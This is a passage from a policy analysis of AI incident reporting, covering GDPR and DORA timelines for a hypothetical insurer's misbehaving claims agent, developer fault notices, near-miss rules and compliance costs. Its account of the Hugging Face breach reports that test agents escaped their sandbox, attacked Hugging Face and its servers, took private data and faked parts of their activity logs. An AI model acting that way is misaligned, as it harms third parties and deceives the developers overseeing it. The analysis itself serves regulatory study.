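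Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know which model had attacked it. This made little difference to its legal position. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the victim of a cyberattack has the same duty to notify people of a breach whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

Waiting for certainty to report an incident can make things worse. Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A company can avoid having to use a general inbox by looking up each authority's reporting address in advance.

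An early notice should separate what the company knows, what it suspects and what it does not know, and promise a date for the next update. Stating plainly which facts are missing is the best protection against the risks of guessing and of being vague. If the insurer blames the model and the fault turns out to be in the customer search, the insurer will have to correct its notice and may have sent the developer looking for a fault that does not exist. Vagueness is a risk at least for developers, because the European Commission can fine them for supplying incomplete information, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

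### The misdirected records, hour by hour

Suppose the insurer operates in a single EU country and is not listed on a US stock exchange. At 18:00 on Monday its integrator releases an update to the claims agent, describing it only as "minor improvements". The insurer's mail server holds each message for ten minutes before sending it.

| Time | Hours since first call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:10 | 0 | A claimant phones to say that she has received a stranger's medical report. The GDPR's 72 hours and DORA's 24-hour limit start |
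| 09:25 | ¼ | A second claimant calls. The duty manager withdraws the agent's permission to send email |
| 09:40 | ½ | Engineers save the whole set-up and stop deletion. They ask the integrator to keep its records and to pass the same request to the developer |
| 11:30 | 2⅓ | The mail log shows 47 reports addressed to the wrong people since Monday evening. The server has delivered 46 and still holds one |
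| 13:00 | 4 | The insurer classifies the incident as major under DORA, so the first notice is due by 17:00 |
| 15:00 | 6 | Staff finish asking the 46 recipients to delete the reports |
| 16:30 | 7⅓ | The insurer files its first DORA notice |
| 18:00 | 9 | Replayed traces suggest that the model is behaving normally |
| Wednesday 10:00 | 25 | The insurer tells the 46 people whose reports went astray |
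| 12:00 | 27 | It files the GDPR notice and gives the cause as unknown |
| 16:00 | 31 | The integrator says that its update changed both the instructions and the customer search |
| Friday 09:10 | 72 | The GDPR deadline passes |
| 16:30 | 79⅓ | The second DORA report is due, 72 hours after the first |
| Following Monday | – | Tests identify the search tool as the cause |
| Following Tuesday | – | The insurer updates both authorities and corrects the number of reports |

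By midday on Tuesday the insurer knows enough to file a report under the GDPR. The duty to report depends on the exposure of medical data, which nobody disputes, so the insurer can file before it knows whether the model, its instructions or a tool was at fault. The 72-hour deadline is a maximum, so waiting until Friday for the integrator's answer would be hard to defend.

The notice could read: "Between Monday evening and Tuesday morning, our AI claims system emailed 46 medical reports to the wrong people. We have stopped it from sending email. We do not yet know whether the AI model, its instructions or the customer search caused the error. We will write again by next Tuesday."

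Whether DORA requires a report is less clear. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) lists some of its thresholds, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000. The 46 people affected here are far below the first threshold. But the rules also consider lost confidentiality and damage to reputation, and medical reports in strangers' inboxes plausibly involve both. The insurer files because an unnecessary notice takes only a few hours, while a missing one could bring a penalty.

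Neither the AI Act nor the state laws on frontier AI require anything from the insurer in this case. It records both conclusions in case someone later asks why it did not report.

Finding the cause takes six days, mostly because the insurer doesn't have the integrator's instructions. On Tuesday evening the insurer's engineers send the current model the exact inputs from last week's traces, and it handles them as well as before, so a change in the model is unlikely. The other possible causes are the instructions and the search tool, which both changed in the same update. On Monday the integrator supplies the old versions. The errors disappear with the old search tool and the new instructions, and return when the versions are swapped. The cause is the updated search tool, which had started to match surnames alone.

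The same tests show that the agent had also posted five reports to the wrong accounts on the insurer's website, which the mail log does not cover. The total rises from 46 to 51. The insurer immediately tells the five additional people, corrects the notices and adds the website to its monitoring. DORA's final report is due within a month of the second report, and the insurer closes the case after filing it.

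### When the developer reports the fault

When the developer reports a fault, the insurer starts with a cause and must look for the harm. Suppose the developer announces that, from 1 to 10 November, one model version sometimes ignored the end of inputs longer than 20,000 tokens. The insurer's agent handled 20,000 claims in those ten days.

The insurer first searches its traces for runs that match the version name, dates and input length in the notice. It finds 1,200 runs and sorts them by what happened to the claimant. In 300 of them, the agent refused the claim or paid less than the claimant asked for, so staff recheck all 300. At 15 minutes each, this takes 75 hours.

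For the other 900, a random sample may be enough. If staff recheck 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the unchecked 600 contain no more than about seven. If they find even one or two, they should probably check the rest.

This search depends on records made before anyone knew of the fault. If the insurer had kept only 1% of its traces, it would have about 12 of the 1,200 runs and would have to recheck every refusal and reduced payment from the ten days. Rechecking 2,000 decisions, for example, would take 500 hours. A vague notice from the developer would also widen the search, so the insurer should ask for the exact version, dates and conditions before it starts.

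If the insurer's staff find that the model ignored an instruction at the end of a file and sent confidential notes to someone, the 72-hour GDPR reporting period starts when they are reasonably certain of that, even if the developer has known about the fault for weeks. The developer's notice does not by itself start the period. Neither does a wrongly refused claim, because no personal data has been disclosed, but the insurer still has to correct the decision under its policy with the customer.

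### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the thresholds

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented AI incident of 2026, and regulators in California and the EU treated it differently. It began in ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Agents stuck on difficult tasks found ways to share notes on a message board and get online, then attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

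Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with AI-assisted monitoring, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. Neither company could explain the event alone, because Hugging Face had the record of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

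At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the breach with each part of the definition. Three of the four categories require physical harm or a catastrophe, and neither occurred, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. They consider it arguable that the models deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke deception. A materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, since the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

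Evidence published after the hearing weakens California's answer. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 26 August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. On the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is still a matter of judgement whether the incident also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem, because officials may need the facts in a report to decide whether the law required that report.

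OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. The argument that it had to do so rests partly on European Commission guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which covers such breaches too. Herbosch concludes that the incident was reportable.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably did not have to be reported under the AI Act, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. Agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied private data into a public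 dataset. If that model was already on the market, the exemption would be harder to use.

OpenAI may have reported because doing so was safer than arguing over whether it had to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a later filing, about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, and points to the Code's statement that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That makes reporting a doubtful case less risky. In the Hugging Face case, however, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

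OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident involving RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model is safe because its developer has reported nothing, or that the law required a report because the developer filed one. OpenAI's customers had nothing to report themselves in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI found no effect on their data or its products.

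### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well eight criteria, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, would pick out the incidents that matter. The first four cover whether AI was a cause, whether the law excludes the subject, whether the event is dangerous enough to escalate before any harm occurs, and whether it belongs to a pattern. The other four cover how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share.

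The researchers applied these criteria to ten incidents to decide whether each called for international coordination ("escalate"), information sharing ("alert") or neither ("discard"). They classified three as "discard", two as "alert" and five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and a flood of sexualised deepfakes. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was obvious.

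The exercise also exposed four blind spots in existing rules, including the AI Act and SB 53. Each has a likely equivalent at the insurer:

| Blind spot | Example from the study | Equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Most triggers wait for confirmed harm | A developer sees that someone has stolen a model's weights, but not what the thief does with them | The agent gains access to every customer record, and nobody knows whether it opened them |
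| Rules assess each incident alone | Grok's image generator made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak | Staff treat 46 wrong emails as 46 small errors |
| Some legal thresholds are impossible to measure | Developers have no scale for "serious harm to a person's health" | A claimant is distressed that a stranger has read a diagnosis |
| Rules expect an event with a beginning and an end | Some chatbot users suffer continuing psychological harm | The agent gradually becomes harsher towards doubtful claims |

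The insurer can deal with the second problem by grouping events that share a cause before it compares them with any threshold, as DORA already requires. For the last problem, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from banking, in which a company sets a normal level of harm and investigates departures from it. If the insurer usually refuses 8% of claims and handles 14,000 a week, chance alone would almost never move the weekly rate by a percentage point. The insurer should therefore investigate a rise to 9%, even if every refusal looks reasonable by itself.

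The results are only suggestive, because the researchers both wrote the criteria and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. In two of the five escalated cases, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, no single type of harm met the framework's severity threshold, so the decision to escalate depended on how the assessors combined the types. One of the discarded cases was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and rules limited to harm caused by AI will not cover that kind of failure to pass on a warning.

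The study also cannot show how many trivial events companies would have to report to a regulator under the same criteria, because all ten incidents had already attracted attention.

### The dispute over near misses

A central question in the debate over reporting near misses is how many trivial reports a requirement would produce. GovAI wants frontier developers to be required to report near misses, and its main example is the Hugging Face breach. The public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the victims and the developers' voluntary statements, even though reporting laws were already in force. A rule that required reports only after deaths would not have covered any of these incidents.

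Practice in other industries gives the proposal some support. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as information about risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident data that apply even when no one was hurt, such as finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

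The Frontier Model Forum objects that this would bring a flood of reports. If the duty extended to deployers and 10,000 companies each had to report one blocked email a week, regulators would receive 520,000 reports a year. Reading each for 15 minutes would take about 80 full-time staff, and most of the reports would show only that a mail filter had worked. Companies would also have a reason to report anything doubtful, as the insurer did under DORA.

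The objection is much weaker against GovAI's proposal, which covers only a handful of developers. California's problem so far seems to be too few reports rather than too many. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". No AI regulator has yet required near-miss reports, so neither the prediction that they would overwhelm their recipients nor GovAI's expectation that they would bring useful lessons has been tested.

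The volume of reports also depends on how the law defines a near miss. Gomez and colleagues' definition counts only close calls that reveal a weakness affecting other systems or countries, which would exclude nearly all blocked emails. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, with a fuller report after the company has dealt with the problem or when officials ask for one. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports. GovAI proposes safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Without them, a company that reports its own close call may invite an investigation that a competitor avoids by not reporting.

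The EU's Code of Practice already separates tracking near misses from reporting them. Hennis points out that developers who sign it must consider near misses when they assess risks and review their safety frameworks, but that the AI Act itself never mentions them. Requiring developers to also file a short report on near misses, limited to failures that could happen at other companies too, seems worth the modest number of reports it would produce. The case for requiring the same of every deployer is weak.

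The one medical report that the mail server still held on Tuesday morning was a near miss for the insurer. The insurer should record it in its own log and include it in its message to the integrator, whose other customers may be using the same faulty search.

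## Estimating the cost and who bears it

A company that connects frontier models to its own systems has to pay for preparation, testing, monitoring and incident response even if no developer asks it for anything. In the two invented examples below, the reporting duties that developers impose account for 5% to 8% of the total cost, although one demanding contract clause could make that share much larger for a small company.

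### A cost formula

The annual cost of dealing with AI incidents has four parts:

annual cost = F + (S × s) + (A × a) + (I × i)

F is the fixed cost of learning the rules, negotiating contracts, and writing and rehearsing an incident plan. S is the number of AI systems, and s is the yearly cost of logging, testing and reviewing each one. A is the number of alerts a year, and a is the cost of checking each one. I is the number of incidents a year, and i is the staff cost of handling each one. The formula leaves out fines, compensation and lost business.

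The small deployer in this example is a furniture retailer with one agent, which answers customers and makes 50,000 tool calls a month. The large one is the insurer, now with ten agents that make 1 million tool calls a month between them. All the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Retailer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | $100 an hour | $100 an hour |
| Fixed programme | 200 hours a year | 800 hours a year |
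| Systems | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of each system | 100 hours, plus $2,000 for computing and storage | The same |
| Alerts | 51 a month, at 10 minutes each | 1,018 a month, at 10 minutes each |
| Incidents | One every five years | Four a year |
| Time per incident | 150 hours | 150 hours |

In the earlier monitoring example, staff needed about 170 hours a month to check the insurer's alerts. At $100 an hour, that costs $204,000 a year.

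| Part of the cost | Retailer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programme | $20,000 (44%) | $80,000 (17%) |
| Systems | $12,000 (27%) | $120,000 (26%) |
| Alerts | $10,200 (23%) | $204,000 (44%) |
| Incidents | $3,000 (7%) | $60,000 (13%) |
| Total | $45,200 | $464,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 tool calls | $75 | $39 |

The retailer pays almost twice as much per tool call because its fixed cost doesn't shrink in proportion to its use of AI. Both companies have to read the same laws and contract. The insurer makes 20 times as many calls, but its programme costs only four times as much.

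Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Retailer's total | Insurer's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45,200 | $464,000 |
| Fixed programme costs half as much | $35,200 | $424,000 |
| A tenth as many false alarms | $36,200 | $284,000 |
| Five times as many false alarms | $85,200 | $1,264,000 |
| Twice as many incidents | $48,200 | $524,000 |
| One extra incident that takes 5,000 hours | $545,200 | $964,000 |

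False alarms account for most of the insurer's costs. A better monitor could save it $180,000 a year, which is more than it spends on its fixed programme and incidents combined. The retailer spends about as much on its fixed programme as on false alarms. A single very long incident would cost the retailer as much as eleven ordinary years, so its average annual cost is a poor guide to what it might have to pay.

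### Subtracting what the company would spend anyway

Suppose that both companies' contracts contain demanding flow-down clauses, and that the developer wrote them only because of its reporting duties. The clauses require customers to keep traces for twelve months instead of three and to answer requests for evidence. Half of all incidents lead to such a request, and each request takes 40 hours. The totals above already include this work:

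| Work that would disappear without the developer's duty | Retailer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the clauses and adapting the incident plan | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Protecting nine more months of traces and keeping them searchable | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Answering requests for evidence | $400 | $8,000 |
| Total | $3,400 | $24,000 |
| Share of annual cost | 7.5% | 5.2% |

Only $24,000 of the insurer's $464,000 in costs should be counted as a transfer arising from developers' reporting duties. The insurer's largest expense, checking alerts, is excluded because a prudent insurer would check them anyway. Even $24,000 is probably too high for a company on today's published standard terms, which contain neither clause.

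Other clauses could cost much more. Suppose the developer also required notice of incidents within 24 hours, including at weekends. Paying someone $200 a day to be on call for 104 weekend days would cost $20,800. The insurer already needs weekend cover because of DORA, so the clause would add nothing to its costs. The retailer has no DORA duty and can meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline on Monday even if it learns of a data breach on Friday evening, so it would have to pay for this cover. The clause would raise the cost passed on to the retailer to $24,200, slightly more than the insurer's, although the retailer uses AI one-twentieth as much.

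If a new contract required the retailer to start monitoring its agent, the full $10,200 for alerts would be a new expense, but not a cost of the reporting law.

### When a developer absorbs the cost

A developer's own reporting costs are mostly fixed. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on a reporting team. If it already charges the most profitable price, raising that price would reduce its profit with or without the team. In the short run, the developer therefore has reason to absorb the cost rather than raise its price. The cost may reach customers later if lower profits discourage investment or keep new competitors out.

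Even if the developer recovered the whole sum through its prices, customers might hardly notice. With sales of $10 billion a year, it would have to raise prices by 0.2%. An insurer that paid $50,000 a year in fees would pay $100 a year more, compared with $24,000 for the extra work in the example.

Costs that grow with each customer's use, such as storing every prompt for longer, are more likely to raise prices. How much depends on competition. In a standard textbook model, companies sell the same product, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each company decides how much to sell. If a cost of $1 per unit falls on every company, the price rises by:

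- 50 cents if there is only one seller;
- 75 cents if there are three;
- close to $1 if there are many.

Competition increases the share passed on here because it has already pushed prices close to costs, leaving little profit to absorb an increase. If only one of the three companies faces the extra $1, the price rises by just 25 cents because customers can buy more from the other two. This could happen under reporting laws with computing thresholds, since a developer just above the threshold may compete with one just below it. Real AI models differ from one another and demand may not follow a straight line, so this pricing model is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

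Buyers can overlook a cost in the contract terms that they would notice in the price. They can easily compare what two developers charge per million tokens, but few will calculate what a clause about keeping traces would cost them. The developer also has little reason to limit how much time its requests take, because it doesn't pay for its customers' time. Some customers might negotiate terms that make the developer pay for long inquiries, which would give it a reason to limit that time.

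A customer's bargaining power depends on how easily it can leave. If moving ten agents to another model would cost the insurer $200,000 in rewriting and testing, the insurer would need more than eight years to recover that sum by avoiding $24,000 a year in extra work, so it would probably stay and accept the clause. Large customers can sometimes get terms changed without leaving, as Anthropic's retreat on data retention showed. A retailer with one agent has little chance of doing so unless its integrator negotiates for many customers at once. An integrator can also spread some of the fixed cost across its customers. If it spent $80,000 on legal advice for 500 customers, each customer's share would be $160.

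### What the official estimates measure

The EU and the US have both estimated the cost of reporting cyber incidents, which is the closest available comparison.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied the proposals that led to July's amendment of the AI Act. It assumes that reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time, including deciding whether the law requires a report, collecting the data and filing. At about €36.50 an hour, this comes to roughly €440. The hourly rate is a salary divided by working hours, and the estimate excludes software and outside lawyers. Small and medium-sized companies that the Commission consulted in September and October 2025 included those costs and gave a range of €500 to €35,000. Companies have an interest in overstating the burden of regulation, but the range may also reflect real differences between incidents.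 When the Commission asked companies directly at a meeting that October, they could not give a figure.

The same document estimates how much companies would save by reporting once, through a single European entry point, instead of separately to each authority. It gives two very different answers:

| Assumption | Reports a year | Cost at €440 each | Saving if the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 organisations each report 1.18 incidents | 188,800 | €83.1 million | €41.5 million |
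| Organisations file as many reports as one EU platform received in 2024 | 1,340 | €589,600 | €294,800 |

The first figure is about 140 times the second. The average of 1.18 incidents comes from a survey by Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks and so benefits if attacks seem common. Many of those incidents might also fall below the legal thresholds for reporting. The second figure is probably too low, because companies are known to under-report and the platform does not collect every kind of report. Based on the second figure, companies would save less each year than the wages of the eight people needed to run the entry point, and building it would cost another €6 million.

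The entry point would not cover reports under the AI Act, so the €440 is a rough guide to what filing an AI incident report might cost. It excludes most of the investigation. Twelve hours is 8% of the 150 hours per incident assumed above.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger number, saying that its digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also changes rules on data and privacy, so this figure is not for the AI Act alone. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the amendment weakens the AI Act's safeguards. If weaker safeguards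 lead to more harm, the people harmed will bear costs that an estimate of administrative savings does not include.

The amendment delays deployers' own reporting duty by sixteen months, which saves them whatever they would have spent on it in that time. It leaves in place frontier developers' duty to report to the AI Office, so it gives those developers no reason to ask their customers for less incident information.

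The American estimate comes from CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule that would require organisations in sectors such as energy and health to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA put the total cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. With future costs discounted by 2% a year, its estimates range from $2.2 billion to $4.1 billion.

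CISA expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports over eleven years. At least a third of the organisations would therefore never file a report, but all of them would have to learn the rule. Industry's share of the cost averages about $4,400 per organisation over the same period. Learning the rule is the largest part of that cost, followed by preserving data and then reporting.

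This supports the view that being ready to report can cost more than reporting. Similarly, a developer's clause requiring customers to keep traces could cost them more in total than the developer's occasional requests for evidence, as it does for both companies in the example. CISA's estimate is much weaker evidence on whether reporting duties pass costs on, because CIRCIA places the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, whereas the frontier AI laws place it on the developer even though the customer may have the evidence.

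The American rule could still change, which could make its final cost lower than the 2024 estimate. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final version had been under White House review since 1 October. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less burden. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), many participants at public meetings wanted CISA to drop the criterion that covers organisations based on their size, but CISA did not commit to a narrower definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

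Claims from companies and professional bodies are harder to use. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), Erik Prusch compares AI compliance to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American financial reporting law that was notoriously expensive to implement. Prusch was a chief financial officer when that law came into force, so he is drawing on experience. But ISACA has a commercial interest because it sells training and certificates in auditing and governance, and the comparison doesn't provide a cost estimate. IBM also has a commercial interest, and its survey implies about nine longer incidents per company per year. If each took the insurer 150 hours, the insurer's incident costs would rise from $60,000 to $135,000, but many of those incidents were probably much smaller.

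### Do reporting rules create work or save it?

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that sweeping requirements for a national incident database would be cumbersome for developers and customers and could produce information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and adds that reports could lead to lawsuits. Cairncross has similarly said that the government wants cyber incident reporting that is "not overly burdensome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

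Others think that weak rules are the greater risk to customers. McLaughlin (2026) argues in *If AI transparency rules weaken, enterprise tech teams will inherit the risk* that weaker rules shift accountability to the companies that use AI. If a developer does not disclose a fault, each customer has to discover it separately and pay for its own investigation. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure by the companies that use AI would also give their suppliers more reason to fix problems early.

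In the earlier example of a model that ignored the end of long inputs, the insurer would need 150 hours to recheck the affected claims with an exact notice from the developer, and 500 hours if the insurer could not identify those claims. The notice would therefore save it 350 hours, or $35,000. If a reporting rule cost the insurer $24,000 a year and produced one such notice every year and a half, the insurer would roughly break even.

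This argument is weaker under the current laws because developers report incidents to governments, and customers may never hear about them. The fault in the example also would not count as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. The current state laws therefore probably give the insurer little of the $35,000 benefit, though they also seem to impose little of the $24,000 cost. A rule that required developers to warn affected customers would be more likely to save those customers work than one that required only a confidential report.

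Cybersecurity offers some evidence that reporting can reduce harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study that found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft, on average, where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Fear of exposure may have made companies more careful. CISA cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that organisations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a vulnerability quickly after CISA issued an alert about it. That probably overstates the effect of the alerts, since CISA tends to warn about the most dangerous vulnerabilities, which organisations would hurry to fix anyway. Neither result shows how much AI reporting would save, and the second depends on an agency that passes warnings on.

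### Designs that would move the cost

| Design | Work it could save a deployer | Who would pay instead |
|---|---|---|
| One shared report form | Filing the same facts several times | Government, which has to build and run the system |
| Traces supplied by the developer | Requesting and reconstructing the model's side of a run | Developer, and perhaps all its customers through prices |
| Legal protection for early reports | Lawyers' time before the first notice | People harmed, if the protection is too broad |
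| Thresholds by size | Small companies' reporting duties | Larger companies, or nobody if the information is lost |
| A central body open to users' reports | Investigating a shared fault alone | Taxpayers |

A shared form is the easiest to justify but saves the least. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. By contrast, it says, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. If the insurer files two 12-hour reports for each of its four incidents, a shared form would save it $4,800 a year, about 1% of its total cost. The European Commission estimates that adding another law to its proposed entry point would cost €500,000, so adding the AI Act later would be fairly cheap. These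 changes would reduce the work that developers pass on only if developers agreed to use the same form for their own requests.

Traces supplied by the developer would help more with the investigation. A developer could build one export tool that gave every customer the exact model version, the safety-filter results and as much of the model's reasoning as the developer was willing to release. If this saved the insurer 30 hours per incident, it would save $12,000 a year. The customer would still have to record what its own tools did, and the developer could not export records that a zero-retention agreement had required it to delete. Developers would probably still withhold the full reasoning from customers to keep it from competitors.

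Legal protection addresses the fear that an honest early report will become evidence in a lawsuit. CIRCIA protects organisations from liability for submitting a report, including a voluntary one. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose safe harbours for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records, which makes later investigations harder.

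Protecting reports does not guarantee that companies will take part. American aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but a similar programme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. For AI, the protection would also have to cover what customers tell the developer. Otherwise, someone suing a customer, such as an insurer, could obtain its email to the developer even if the developer's own report was protected. The protection should not prevent claimants from seeking compensation for the incident itself, since that would shift the cost of the harm to them.

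Gailmard and colleagues suggest matching reporting duties to an organisation's size, technical skill and access to the model's outputs. They would require reports from the main developers and let downstream users report voluntarily. This suits the retailer, which pays the most per tool call and knows the least about the model. But size is a poor measure of danger, because a small company can connect an agent to very sensitive systems. A legal exemption also doesn't stop a developer from imposing the same work by contract. To protect small customers from that, the law would have to limit such contract terms, for example by requiring developers to pay them for time spent on evidence requests.

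A central body could save customers the most by noticing that several of them had the same problem and warning the rest. It would need reports from companies that use AI, since developers do not see all the harm. People seldom report to governments unprompted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency (some told more than one). The body would therefore need integrators and deployers to pass on what their customers tell them. It would also need figures on how much people use each model, because 50 reports about a model with a million users may be less worrying than 10 about a model with a thousand.

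An AI incident reporting body needs enough staff to read the reports and send warnings. CISA's estimate for CIRCIA implies an average government cost of about $110 million a year. That is eleven times the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre for testing AI at the time. An AI reporting body that took mandatory reports only from developers could be much smaller. But if it could not afford to analyse voluntary reports, deployers would spend time writing them and get nothing back.
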